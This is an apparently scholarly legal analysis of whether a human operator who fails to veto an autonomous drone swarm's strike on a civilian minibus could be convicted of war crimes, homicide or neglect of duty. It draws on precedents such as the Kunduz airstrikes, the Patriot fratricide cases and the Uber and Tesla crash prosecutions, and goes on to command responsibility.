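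A charge of murder would better fit an operator who stays silent. In Katanga, the ICC judges' definition of murder as a war crime covers someone who deliberately fails to act, aware that a death will follow in the ordinary course of events. The judges added that the accused needn't have reached any conclusion about the victim's legal status, as long as they knew the relevant facts. An operator who sees children at the minibus windows therefore knows enough, even without thinking of them as civilians. However, the judges were applying the rules for internal wars. In a war between states, the closest crime is wilful killing, which mainly covers the killing of people who are in the enemy's hands, and the passengers of a minibus struck from the air probably aren't.

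National courts don't all use the ICC's definition of intent. Britain's International Criminal Court Act 2001 copies it from Article 30, but German criminal law treats dolus eventualis as a form of intent. A German court could in principle convict an operator whom the ICC would acquit.

### Strikes that nobody aimed at civilians

In most cases like the minibus, nobody wanted to hit civilians. Bo expects autonomous weapons to breach the ban on indiscriminate attacks more often than the ban on targeting civilians. An indiscriminate attack strikes military and civilian targets without distinguishing between them, for example because the attacker doesn't direct it at a specific military objective.

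Neither AP I nor the Rome Statute has a war crime that matches this ban. AP I lists a crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, but it applies only to attackers who know that the civilian harm will be excessive. That makes it a crime of disproportionate attack, which doesn't fit the deaths in the minibus because they weren't incidental to a strike on something else.

Judges have filled the gap by treating some indiscriminate attacks as attacks on civilians. Bo cites the ICTY's Blaškić and Galić cases and the ICC's Ntaganda case as examples, but she thinks the two kinds of attack are inherently different, because an indiscriminate attacker fails to aim, while someone attacking civilians aims at them. The Katanga judges accepted that an indiscriminate attack can be evidence of an intent to hit civilians, especially when civilian damage is very great. But they said such an attack doesn't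 automatically prove that intent, and that civilians must be the primary target.

This would make it hard to convict an operator who let all twelve strikes in Variant C pass unread. If eleven of the targets were troop carriers and one was a minibus, the pattern would suggest that the operator expected the swarm to hit military vehicles. The case would be different if eight of the twelve were farm trucks and the operator had already watched the swarm destroy several others that morning without stopping it. A prosecutor who has to prove intent should therefore collect the record of the whole mission.

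### Looking away on purpose

Suppose the operator in Variant B picked up the phone to avoid seeing what the swarm was about to hit. Many legal systems treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. Under the Model Penal Code, a person who is aware of a high probability that something is true counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe it is false. American courts often also require deliberate steps to avoid finding out.

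The operator took such a step, but the required high probability is usually missing. If the software is right 92% of the time, any one announcement has an 8% chance of being wrong. That error rate is frightening for a weapon, but it doesn't make it highly probable that this vehicle is a minibus. The doctrine would fit better if the operator had heard on the radio that a bus was coming down the road, or had vetoed the same minibus a minute earlier and didn't want to see it again.

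An operator who ignores the screen for a whole mission poses a harder problem. Over fifty announcements that are each 92% reliable, the chance of at least one mistake is about 98% if errors are independent. The operator can be practically certain that the swarm will hit something it shouldn't, without knowing what or when. A prosecutor could argue that this is enough for murder, since a killer doesn't need to know who the victim will be. But some of the mistaken strikes will hit wrecks or decoys rather than people, and the risk of error in the particular strike before the court was still only 8%. A court would more likely call this serious recklessness.

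At the ICC, then, the operator could be better off for not having looked, which is an undesirable result. A court that accepts recklessness as sufficient fault avoids this, because someone who looks away so as not to know is aware of the risk.

A cursory review raises a similar question. Bo quotes a report in +972 Magazine on Lavender, a program that suggested people for the Israeli military to target. One source said that staff spent about 20 seconds on each person, just to make sure the target was male. Such a check is a weak defence for a reviewer who knows it can't catch the error that matters.

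### The Kunduz airstrike

On September 4, 2009, the German colonel Georg Klein ordered an airstrike on two petrol tankers that the Taliban had hijacked near Kunduz in Afghanistan. The strike killed an estimated 142 people, dozens of them civilians, according to The Local's *Klein unlikely to be disciplined over air strike* (2010). German federal prosecutors investigated Klein and the sergeant who had relayed his instructions to the aircraft. The formal investigation ran from March 12 to April 16, 2010, according to their closing decision, the Generalbundesanwalt's *Ermittlungsverfahren gegen Oberst Klein und Hauptfeldwebel W* (2010).

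The Bundesanwaltschaft concluded in *Ermittlungsverfahren wegen des Luftangriffs vom 4. September 2009 eingestellt* (2010) that neither man had committed an offence under Germany's code of international crimes or its ordinary criminal code. The decisive point was Klein's belief that only insurgents were at the tankers. An informant had repeatedly said so by telephone, and the people in the aircraft's infrared video were dots that nobody could tell apart. Since Klein didn't expect to kill civilians, he lacked the intent required for a war crime. The prosecutors also considered the strike lawful on the information he had, so the killings were justified under ordinary homicide law.

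The actual number of civilian dead therefore made no difference to his guilt. Klein had also refused the American pilots' suggestion of a low pass to scatter the crowd first, but this did not help the victims' families. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights found that Germany had investigated the deaths adequately. Klein faced no disciplinary punishment, and the army later promoted him to general.

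An operator who trusts the words "troop carrier" on a console resembles Klein, who relied on an informant. But the operator in Variant B has a weaker defence. Klein had formed a belief about the people at the tankers and had asked for confirmation, while the operator only trusted the software in general and had no belief about this vehicle. If the image was clear, the operator could also have corrected the mistake by glancing at the screen, whereas Klein could not have corrected his from the infrared video. These differences matter most for a charge of negligence, and they don't establish the intent that a war crime requires.

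Bo worries that such outcomes make it too easy to attribute civilian deaths to error. She quotes the scholars Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who describe how an officer estimating casualties can blame the commander for demanding the estimate, while the commander can blame the intelligence. An operator can also blame the software.

### Honest mistakes

Under Article 32 of the Rome Statute, a mistake of fact is a defence if it means the accused lacked the required mental element. The mistake doesn't have to be reasonable. Bo discusses Heller's example of a soldier who attacks a vehicle he genuinely believes to be an enemy tank, which Heller calls a non-criminal accident. By the same reasoning, an operator who studied the image and honestly believed it showed a troop carrier is not a war criminal, even if every colleague would have seen a minibus. However, the more unreasonable the mistake, the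 less likely judges are to believe it was honest.

Under section 16 of the German Criminal Code, someone who doesn't know a relevant fact lacks intent, but a court can still convict them of a lesser, negligent offence. The defence to negligent killing is that a careful operator would have made the same mistake. The timed test with other operators would be useful evidence for this defence too.

An operator may also recognise the minibus but believe that every vehicle in the search area is a lawful target. That is a mistake of law, which courts rarely accept as an excuse.

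### An order to veto only when certain

Suppose the launch commander has told the operator to veto a strike only if they are certain that the target is civilian. The order reverses the presumption of civilian status, because any doubt counts in favour of the strike. The operator thinks there is a 60% chance that the vehicle is a minibus, but follows the order and does not veto the strike.

At the ICC the operator would hardly need the order as a defence, because 60% confidence falls short of virtual certainty. In a court that accepts recklessness, that defence could decide the case. The Rome Statute treats orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity as manifestly unlawful, but it has no such rule for war crimes, so judges have to look at the particular order. In an American court-martial, obedience is a defence unless the accused knew the order was unlawful or a person of ordinary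 sense would have known.

The order isn't obviously unlawful to the operator. States disagree about how much doubt should stop an attack, and an operator may reasonably assume that military lawyers have approved the rule. Still, even the Norwegian standard, one of the more permissive, would rule out a strike on a vehicle that is probably civilian. An operator who had legal training, or who had heard colleagues object to the rule, would have a weaker defence.

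English law has no general defence of superior orders, but an order can affect whether a jury considers the operator's conduct bad enough for manslaughter. The order also largely rules out a charge of neglecting a duty, since the operator did what the unit required. It does not help the operator in Variant A, who was certain.

### When a killing in war is homicide

If the mental element for a war crime is missing, a prosecutor may turn to the ordinary law of homicide. The first obstacle is that soldiers have legal protection for lawful acts of war. A soldier who kills enemy soldiers in accordance with IHL does not commit murder, and an enemy state that captures the soldier may not prosecute them for the killing.

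The protection also covers some deaths of civilians. If everyone involved took all feasible precautions and reasonably mistook the minibus for a troop carrier, the strike was a lawful act of war and there is no basis for a homicide charge. An operator who knowingly lets a drone kill civilians, as in Variant A, is clearly not protected.

Variant B lies between the two, because the strike breached IHL but may not have been a war crime. A defence lawyer could argue that soldiers keep their protection until they commit a war crime. If courts accepted this, it would be almost impossible to try a soldier for a careless killing in combat. The argument is more convincing in the enemy's courts, since the protection exists mainly to stop states from treating captured soldiers as ordinary criminals. IHL doesn't prevent a state from holding its own soldiers to a higher standard, so a homicide trial is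 most plausible in the operator's own country.

### Manslaughter and neglect of duty in three countries

American prosecutors usually charge American service members with offences under military law instead of war crimes. Involuntary manslaughter covers an unlawful killing by culpable negligence and carries up to ten years in prison. Culpable negligence means carelessness with a culpable disregard for the foreseeable consequences to others. Negligent homicide requires only a lack of ordinary care and carries up to three years. Crootof cites *United States v. Kick* (1979), in which a military court defended punishing simple negligence because careless acts are so dangerous in the armed forces.

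An American prosecutor could also charge dereliction of duty. The prosecutor would have to prove that the operator had a duty, knew or had reason to know of it, and neglected it. Simple neglect carries up to three months' confinement, or 18 months if it results in death. Wilful neglect that results in death carries up to two years.

British service members remain subject to English criminal law abroad. Manslaughter by gross negligence carries up to life imprisonment. The prosecution must prove that the operator owed the victim a duty of care and breached it, that there was a serious and obvious risk of death, that the breach caused the death, and that the breach was bad enough to be criminal.

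*R v Rose* (2017) could help the operator with the phone. An optometrist failed to examine the back of a boy's eyes properly and missed the signs of a condition that later killed him. The Court of Appeal quashed her manslaughter conviction because the risk of death had to be obvious from what she knew at the time, not from what she would have learned by examining him properly. The operator could argue that the danger to the minibus would have become obvious only if they had looked. But few routine eye tests reveal a fatal illness, while everyone at a weapons console knows that attacking the wrong target may kill someone, so a jury could find that the risk was obvious before the operator looked at anything.

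The duty of care may be a bigger obstacle in England. In *Mulcahy v Ministry of Defence* (1996), the Court of Appeal held that a soldier owed no duty of care in negligence to a comrade during battle. That was a claim for damages, but the duty in manslaughter largely follows the civil law. A prosecutor would argue that an operator far from the fighting, whose job includes protecting civilians, is in a different position. If that argument fails, the prosecutor could turn to section 15 of the Armed Forces Act 2006, which makes it an offence to fail without reasonable excuse to perform a duty, or to perform one negligently. The maximum sentence is two years.

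In Germany, negligent killing under section 222 of the Criminal Code carries up to five years in prison or a fine. The offence requires that the operator failed to take the care the situation called for, and that the death was foreseeable and avoidable. The requirements for omissions also apply.

German military criminal law has no general offence of neglecting one's duty. But under section 21 of the Military Criminal Code, a soldier who fails to follow an order through gross carelessness and so causes a serious consequence, such as a danger to life, faces up to two years in prison. The charge fits Variant B if the operator had an order to check every target. Without such an order, disciplinary measures may be the only option.

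The table assumes that the court can treat an omission as an act and that the operator's job included checking targets.

| Variant | War crime | Homicide | Neglect of duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: recognises the minibus | Yes, in most courts that punish omissions; less certain at the ICC | Yes, as an intentional killing | Yes, but far too mild |
| B: looks at a phone | Not at the ICC; elsewhere only if the operator knew of the risk | Possible, if a look would have led to a veto in time | Yes |
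| C: twelve announcements at once | Very unlikely, unless the operator knowingly ignored a duty to abort | Only if the operator should have aborted | Only if orders required an abort or a report of overload |
| D: link too slow for any veto | No | No | Only if the operator knew of the fault and didn't report it |

In a different version of Variant D, the operator recognises the minibus and decides not to veto, unaware that the link is too slow for a veto to work. Their silence didn't cause the deaths, but they are no better a person than the operator in Variant A. German law could punish this as an attempt, even though the operator could not have saved anyone. English law probably couldn't, because its general offence of attempt requires an act.

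### Whether taking a risk should be a war crime

Crootof argues that if nobody acted wilfully, nobody can be convicted over an autonomous weapon under existing international law, and nobody should be. She counts recklessness as wilful, so her argument would protect an operator who forgot to watch the screen but not one who knew of a serious risk and ignored it.

She objects mainly to making negligence a war crime. Fatal accidents are normal in war, so if negligence were enough, every commander would be a war criminal. Prosecutions would then look political, or nobody would bring them. She also fears that a rule written for autonomous weapons would spread to all other weapons, since punishing the careless use of only one kind would be hard to justify.

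A few precedents go against her view. She notes that Azerbaijan and the Netherlands allow convictions for war crimes committed negligently. In 1921 a German court in Leipzig convicted a captain of causing death through culpable negligence, after he passed on what he wrongly believed was an order to kill wounded enemies. She points out that a court today would probably treat his conduct as intentional.

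Ohlin (2016), in *The Combatant's Stance*, is more concerned with recklessness, which he expects to be the usual problem. He is writing about commanders who deploy a weapon knowing that its attacks may be unlawful, but his argument also applies to an operator who knowingly lets an unchecked strike pass. It seems wrong to him to acquit such a person, but also to convict them of the same crime as someone who murders prisoners, because the name of an offence should reflect how guilty a person is. National laws separate murder from manslaughter, but international law has no equivalent distinction. He doesn't think it is enough for judges to adjust the sentence.

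He considers convicting the reckless person as an accomplice, but an accomplice has to help someone else commit a crime, and here the only other possible perpetrator is a machine. He thinks a new, lesser offence of recklessly committing an international crime is more promising, though he doubts that the ICC's member states would readily adopt one.

Bo expects the law to move in a similar direction, with cases depending less on direct intent and more on which risks the person could foresee and understand. When she wrote in 2025, nobody had prosecuted a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or AI targeting system. She also worries that courts may blame operators for failures that began elsewhere in the system.

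Lowering the standard may change less than its supporters hope. Bo's earlier research, summarised in the Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, suggests that people working with such systems would often lack even dolus eventualis, because the systems change what their users perceive and understand. An operator who has watched the software get two hundred targets right may sincerely stop seeing any risk in the next one.

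Ohlin's lesser offence seems to best fit an operator who knew of the danger and ignored it. Crootof's objection to negligent war crimes is persuasive, but it has much less force against a manslaughter charge in the operator's own country, where the public can tell from the name of the offence that the killing wasn't deliberate. If the operator merely forgot the screen, the criminal law should not go much further than that charge or one of neglecting a duty.

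## How people supervising automated systems have been judged so far

As of December 6, 2026, no public report showed any country prosecuting or disciplining someone for failing to veto an autonomous strike. It may have happened without being reported, because armed forces often keep disciplinary measures confidential. The Zaporizhzhia strike of July 2026 could not have led to such a case because, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, the drones had no radio link to an operator. *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) still treats criminal responsibility as an open question when AI leads people to the wrong target.

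An investigator therefore has to reason from similar cases, most of which involve air-defence crews or the drivers of partly automated cars.

### Air-defence crews

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system has had a veto mode for decades. In this automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, whereas in semi-automatic mode it holds fire until an operator authorises the shot (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*). Hawley, an Army psychologist, had warned since 1992 against relying on the automatic mode. Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003.

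On March 22, 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The software had misclassified the descending jet as a radar-homing missile. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, and fired. They complied with their rules of engagement, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The British board of inquiry thought the system would probably have reclassified the jet if the crew had waited, but their training had taught them to fire early and trust the system. The board also cited overly broad classification criteria, communications equipment that was still in transit and a fault in the Tornado's identification system. American investigators found no negligence by the crew, and nobody faced charges or discipline, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe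 Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

The second case, on April 2, is closer to a missing veto. After the loss of the Tornado, Patriot units had put their launchers on standby, apparently because commanders wanted a second look before each shot, but had left the system in automatic mode. Radar interference then produced a false missile track. By Hawley's account, the tactical director, an officer at the battalion's command post, ordered the launchers back to "ready", intending only to prepare them. The first available launcher fired automatically, and its missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. US Central Command's summary, reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), instead describes a deliberate order to launch, given after two batteries and the command centre had reinforced one another's mistake.

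An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not terminating the engagement after launch. This is the closest known precedent for punishing an operator for not vetoing one. Hawley thinks the reprimand was unwarranted and that the board judged with hindsight, since the crews had done what their training taught them. A Central Command spokeswoman said in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted. The Army therefore probably never issued the reprimand, but her statement doesn't quite rule one out because the Army classes reprimands as administrative measures. No one faced charges for the classification criteria or the training either.

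If Hawley is right, the tactical director either didn't know or forgot that the system would fire by default. An operator who had never learned that the swarm would strike unless vetoed would have a similar defence, and an investigator should check the training records to see whether the operator was taught this.

In a more recent case, in December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy jets over the Red Sea and hit one, whose crew ejected. Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* reports that Navy investigators found the battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire until almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. The ship had fired both missiles within about a minute, so a slightly faster order might have changed nothing. The investigators also described rushed training and weeks of failures in the data link and identification equipment. The Navy relieved the ship's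 captain in January 2025 but has declined to specify what other action it took, so the outcome for the battle watch captain is unknown.

These crews thought they were shooting at incoming missiles. In the minibus case, the vehicle is not attacking anyone, so the operator has less reason to let a doubtful strike pass. The people the crews hit were also on the same side as the crews, so none of these inquiries had to apply the rules protecting civilians.

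### The hospital in Kunduz

On October 3, 2015, an American AC-130 gunship attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in the Afghan city of Kunduz and killed 42 people. The crew chose the target and fired themselves, so this was not an autonomous strike, but a headquarters at Bagram airfield had a chance to stop it. About a minute before opening fire, the crew radioed the target's coordinates to the headquarters. The hospital was on the headquarters' no-strike list, but nobody there noticed the match. MSF telephoned about 12 minutes into the attack, but the call didn't stop it in time, and it lasted about half an hour.

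Central Command's investigators concluded in 2016 that the crew had meant to attack a nearby building held by the Taliban. They found that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but that this was not a war crime because nobody had intended to strike a hospital. The military disciplined 16 people, with measures including removal from command and letters of reprimand, but none faced criminal charges. MSF objected to the military investigating itself and called for an independent inquiry.

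As in the German case of 2009, an honest mistake about the target ruled out a war crime. But in the American case, investigators also found breaches of IHL, and commanders punished people for them without a trial. An American operator in Variant B, who broke a rule but had no wish to hurt civilians, seems likely to be treated the same way.

A strike that kills civilians doesn't always lead to discipline, though. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after its crew and their superiors had followed the wrong car for hours. The Air Force general who reviewed the strike said that video showed a child in the area about two minutes before the launch, but that a viewer would have had to be looking for the child to notice. No one was disciplined (Baldor, 2021, *No troops disciplined in US strike killing Afghan civilians*).

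### The drivers

Criminal courts have convicted people for failing to supervise an automated system on the road. On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the street. Rafaela Vasquez was the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over if the software failed. According to federal accident investigators, the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian and sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before impact. Vasquez had been looking down for most of that time. Police said she was streaming a television show on her phone. Her lawyers said she was only listening to it and was checking work messages on another device.

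The investigators thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to react. But they also blamed Uber for poor oversight of its safety drivers and for doing too little about the drivers' tendency to stop paying attention. Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, and had disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. In 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years' probation.

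Vasquez's case is the closest match for Variant B because her job was to stop a machine that would otherwise carry on. But she had to watch the road continuously and received no useful warning. The swarm operator does receive one, so looking at a phone is easier to excuse between announcements and harder to excuse once a countdown has started.

The other conviction was of an ordinary Tesla owner, Kevin Aziz Riad. On December 29, 2019, his car left a freeway in Los Angeles County with its Autopilot driver assistance on, ran a red light at 74 miles per hour and killed two people in another car. Nobody had applied the brakes in the six minutes before the crash, although signs near the end of the freeway warned drivers to slow down. Aziz Riad had a hand on the wheel, but the public evidence doesn't establish where he was looking. Prosecutors charged him with two counts of vehicular manslaughter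 and didn't charge Tesla. He pleaded no contest, and in June 2023 a judge sentenced him to two years' probation.

Both cases ended in pleas, so no jury decided how much attention a court can fairly expect from someone watching a machine that is usually right. Neither case set a precedent on that point, even in its own state.

A civil jury in Miami weighed a driver's fault against a manufacturer's. In April 2019, George McGee was bending down to pick up his phone when his Tesla, with Autopilot on, drove through a junction in Florida at about 62 miles per hour. The Tesla hit a parked car, killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured her boyfriend. In August 2025, the jury assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and the rest to McGee. It ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to ifeng's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), a Chinese news report.

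The $243 million verdict against Tesla is still under appeal. In November 2026, Tesla asked the appeal court to throw it out, arguing that the driver's recklessness caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The victims argue that the jury had enough evidence to find that McGee had been misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

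A criminal court can't assign an operator 67% of the guilt. But the victims' argument can help the operator's defense, because an operator whose instructors exaggerated the software's reliability is less likely to have known that looking away was dangerous.

### Distraction and overload

| Case | Time to react | What the person was doing | Outcome for that person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, Tornado | About one minute | Watching the screen | No charge or discipline |
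| Patriot, F/A-18 | Not public | Responding to a false missile track | Reprimand recommended, but officially no discipline |
| Gettysburg | About a minute from the first report to the last launch | Handling confused reports | Unknown |
| Kunduz headquarters | About a minute before the first shot, then half an hour | On duty, but missed the match with the no-strike list | Unclear; the military disciplined 16 people overall |
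| Uber | 5.6 seconds from the car's first detection | Looking down | Guilty plea, three years' probation |
| Tesla, Los Angeles | Unclear, but no braking for six minutes | Unclear, with a hand on the wheel | No-contest plea, two years' probation |

Courts and armed forces seem to punish distraction more readily than overload or misplaced trust in a system. That would favour the operator in Variant C over the one in Variant B. But only a handful of cases exist, almost all of them American, and the two convictions are of civilians. The soldiers may have escaped prosecution because they were paying attention, or because armed forces rarely prosecute their own members for mistakes in combat, and the cases don't show which. Distraction is also easier to prove, because a phone record or a dashboard video can quickly show it to a jury, whereas an expert has to explain overload.

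A soldier who acts under time pressure can also be sentenced to prison, as a case in Iran shows. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence systems, covers the January 2020 missile attack on a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, which killed 176 people. An Iranian general said that the operator had lost contact with his superiors and had ten seconds to decide. In 2023, an Iranian court sentenced the missile unit's commander to 13 years for firing without permission, which is easier to treat as a crime than failing to veto an attack. Victims' families called the trial a sham.

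The road cases are also a poor guide to judging an operator who doesn't veto a strike. A driver never has a good reason to let a car hit someone, so a failure to brake needs an explanation. A swarm operator is supposed to let lawful strikes pass, so on most missions silence will be the correct response to most announcements. The operator also faces an enemy who will use decoys and attack the radio link, a problem drivers don't have. A prosecutor who relies on the Uber case would have to show that a phone distracted the operator and that enemy action didn't cause the missed veto.

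### Britain's immunity for the person in the driving seat

Britain has tried to settle in advance when the person in a self-driving car is to blame. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the government authorise a car as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally, in specified places and circumstances, without anyone monitoring it so they can intervene immediately. A company or other suitable person must take general responsibility for keeping the car up to that standard.

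Under Part 2 of Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, *Criminal liability for vehicle use*, the person in the driving seat is treated as a "user-in-charge" rather than an ordinary driver while an authorised self-driving feature is switched on. A user-in-charge commits no offence arising from the way the car drives. They must still be sober, licensed and awake, but they don't have to watch the road.

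If the car needs help, it issues a "transition demand" for the person to take control within a set period. The person keeps the immunity until that period ends, and is then responsible for the driving even if they never took over. The period must be long enough for them to get ready and take control, and the car must keep driving safely in the meantime. The car must also deal safely with a person who doesn't respond. If an offence results from its failure to do so, the person keeps the immunity.

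The immunity has three other exceptions. It doesn't cover offences caused by where the car is parked once the person has chosen to leave it, or unpaid tolls. It also doesn't cover people who deliberately tamper with the equipment so that the feature works outside its authorised conditions, or who know that someone else has done so. It is a separate offence to switch the feature on when a careful user would see that the car is in a dangerous state.

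The government hasn't yet fixed the length of the transition period. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) cites an international rule for automated lane-keeping that requires at least ten seconds, the same as the veto window in the minibus case. If no one responds in that time, the car brings itself to a safe stop, whereas the swarm strikes. The Act isn't fully in force either, and CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives the second half of 2027 as the expected date.

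The Act would not have protected Vasquez or Aziz Riad, because both of their cars relied on a human to watch the road. Its immunity applies only when the government has decided that a car doesn't need one.

### What a military version would need

A state that copied the British model could give swarm operators immunity only where it had judged the software able to verify targets on its own. Operators would have no immunity if the lawfulness of the strikes depended on their check.

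The swarm would also need a safe default for when the operator doesn't respond. On the British model, it could strike without approval when it met the authorised standard, but would otherwise have to request approval and hold fire if no answer came. This would save the minibus in Variants B, C and D, provided the software classed the target as doubtful. If the software wrongly classed it as meeting the standard, the swarm would hit the minibus without requesting approval. Holding fire can also get people killed, so stopping is a less reliable safe option in war than on a road.

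The response time would have to allow for link delays and for several announcements at once. The British rules on transition demands don't have to deal with this because each person sits in one car. For cars with no one in charge on board, the Department for Transport has asked how many vehicles one remote assistant should support, which is closer to the case of one operator with thirty drones.

None of the British Act's listed exceptions to immunity covers a user-in-charge who sees that the car is about to hit someone and does nothing. If military law copied the immunity without adding such an exception, it could protect the operator in Variant A. That protection would conflict with the duty to repress grave breaches under AP I, and it would not bind the ICC or an enemy state's courts. A military version of the immunity should therefore end as soon as the operator recognises that a target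 is unlawful and can still stop the strike.

The burden of proof would need to change too. In Britain, a person who claims the immunity must prove that they were the user-in-charge and, usually, that the transition period had not ended. A swarm operator would need link and console logs to prove anything similar, but the armed forces hold those logs and may classify them. It would be fairer to make the prosecution disprove the immunity once the operator had raised it, and to require the armed forces to preserve the logs and give the defence access.

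## The commander who set the window

The launch commander sent thirty drones to search the area with one operator and a ten-second veto window. If the operator could not have saved the minibus, a prosecutor will want to know whether sending the swarm out under those conditions was a crime. One approach is command responsibility, under which a superior is guilty because a subordinate committed a crime that the superior should have prevented or punished. The other is to charge the commander directly with launching the attack.

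People probably expect too much of command responsibility. Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, describes it as a "panacea" that people prescribe whenever an autonomous weapon seems to leave nobody to blame. She thinks it mostly fails to solve that problem, and Variant C shows why.

### What a prosecutor has to prove

The doctrine's best-known early case is that of Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general whose troops killed many thousands of civilians in the Philippines. An American military commission sentenced him to death in 1945. Vuletić, in *Rethinking Command Responsibility in the Context of Emerging AI Weapons*, calls the judgment a turning point because it made commanders liable for crimes they hadn't ordered but had failed to prevent. Yamashita said he had lost contact with his troops and didn't know what they were doing. The US Supreme Court refused to intervene, but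 Justice Frank Murphy objected that American forces had wrecked Yamashita's communications and then condemned him for losing control. A launch commander might make a similar complaint if the enemy jammed the radio link, though it would be weaker if the commander had expected the jamming.

Later treaties set out what the prosecution must prove. Under Article 86(2) of AP I, superiors are responsible for a subordinate's breach if they knew of it, or had information that should have led them to expect it, and didn't take all feasible measures against it. Article 87 requires commanders to prevent grave breaches and, where necessary, to suppress and report them. The ICRC regards command responsibility as customary law in both international and civil wars. Article 28 of the Rome Statute has four main elements:

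- The superior had effective control over the subordinate, which means a real ability to prevent or punish the crime.
- The superior knew about the crime or, in the case of a military commander, should have known.
- The superior failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress it, or to report it to the authorities.
- The subordinate committed a crime, or was about to.

The crime must also result from the superior's failure to exercise proper control, although judges disagree about how strong that causal link has to be.

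"Should have known" is a low standard for a war crime. The Yugoslavia tribunal required that a commander already had some information pointing to the crimes. The ICC's judges have read Article 28 as requiring commanders to actively find out what their forces are doing. A commander can therefore be guilty through negligence, while the subordinate who commits the crime must normally have acted with intent.

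The case of Jean-Pierre Bemba shows the limits of what courts expect of commanders. Bemba was a Congolese politician whose militia murdered, raped and pillaged in the Central African Republic in 2002 and 2003. The ICC convicted him in 2016, but its appeal judges acquitted him three to two in 2018. According to the summary of the appeal judgment in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020), shortcomings in a commander's measures count only if they were serious and the commander knew of them and could have corrected them. Judges must also consider how hard it is to control troops from far away.

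The majority also allowed a commander to choose the measure that disrupts operations least, as long as it can reasonably be expected to prevent the crimes. That would help a launch commander who chose a shorter window to avoid slowing the mission, but only if an operator still had time to veto an engagement.

### Is the operator the drones' commander?

A prosecutor might try to use the doctrine against the operator by arguing that someone who supervises thirty drones is in the same position as an officer with thirty soldiers. This would matter most in Variant B, where the operator with the phone probably lacks the intent the ICC requires for attacking civilians but certainly should have known what the screen showed.

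Spadaro rejects the comparison because command responsibility concerns a relationship between people. The ICC's list of signs of effective control includes the power to promote, discipline and investigate subordinates, and whether the commander represents the ideology they share. None of these makes sense for a drone. An officer can withdraw or replace a drone and limit where it flies, but armed forces make such decisions about all their weapons without considering them subordinates.

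Her best argument is that a commander must repress crimes or refer them to the authorities, but nobody can discipline a drone or put it on trial. If effective control means being able to carry out these duties, the operator doesn't have it over any machine. She adds that an operator can't control a swarm as such, only change how its members respond to one another and to their surroundings.

Buchan and Tsagourias take the opposite view. They are writing about software that attacks computer networks, but their reasoning would apply to drones too. They argue that a commander's relationship with such a weapon "resembles and replicates" the one with soldiers, because both make choices within an organised system of command and control. Commanders can give a weapon instructions, monitor it and withdraw it. They can't punish it, but Buchan and Tsagourias read the duty to repress broadly, so that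 commanders can fulfil it by correcting the software or taking the weapon out of service.

A weapon also has no guilty mind, so it is hard to see how it could commit the crime that the doctrine requires. Buchan and Tsagourias suggest that software might meet the ICC's definition of knowledge, since it can register a target and predict that a strike will destroy it. But they prefer the simpler answer that the wrongful act is enough. If a soldier with a severe mental illness kills civilians, a commander who could have stopped the killing is responsible even though the soldier isn't to blame. Spadaro replies that such excuses are exceptions for people who could normally be guilty, whereas a machine never can be.

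Even if a court sided with Buchan and Tsagourias, the operators in Variants C and D would probably avoid conviction. In one of their examples, which is close to a veto window, a weapon reports its selected targets to its commander before attacking them. If it then attacks a civilian network, a court can infer that the commander knew. The court can't infer this if the reports contain too much data to manage, and the inference is also difficult if the attack follows too quickly. Twelve announcements in ten seconds would seem to be too much data and to leave too little time. In Variant D, the operator has no effective control over the strike.

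If the drones counted as subordinates, the ICC could convict the operator in Variant B of a war crime for carelessness, although a soldier who carelessly shot the same passengers with a rifle would not be guilty of one. It is hard to see why supervising a machine should expose someone to a more serious charge than firing a weapon. Spadaro's view avoids this problem. It also better fits the wording of Article 87, which refers to "members of the armed forces" and "other persons".

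### Two ways to adapt the doctrine

In *Command Responsibility*, Miller, a US Army lawyer, uses the doctrine to work out how much control humans must keep over autonomous weapons. His argument doesn't require the weapon to be a subordinate. He concludes that humans must keep enough control for commanders to meet their existing duties. Commanders must be able to understand what the weapon can do and explain it to their troops, limit at least where and when it operates, and investigate when it does something unexpected.

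His example is a weapon that hunts tanks and mistakes other objects for tanks slightly more often than a human would. The commander could confine it to stretches of road far from towns, use it when there is little civilian traffic, or set up roadblocks to keep civilians out. If it still can't tell tanks from civilian vehicles near a town, the commander would need more direct control, perhaps with a human supervising each attack.

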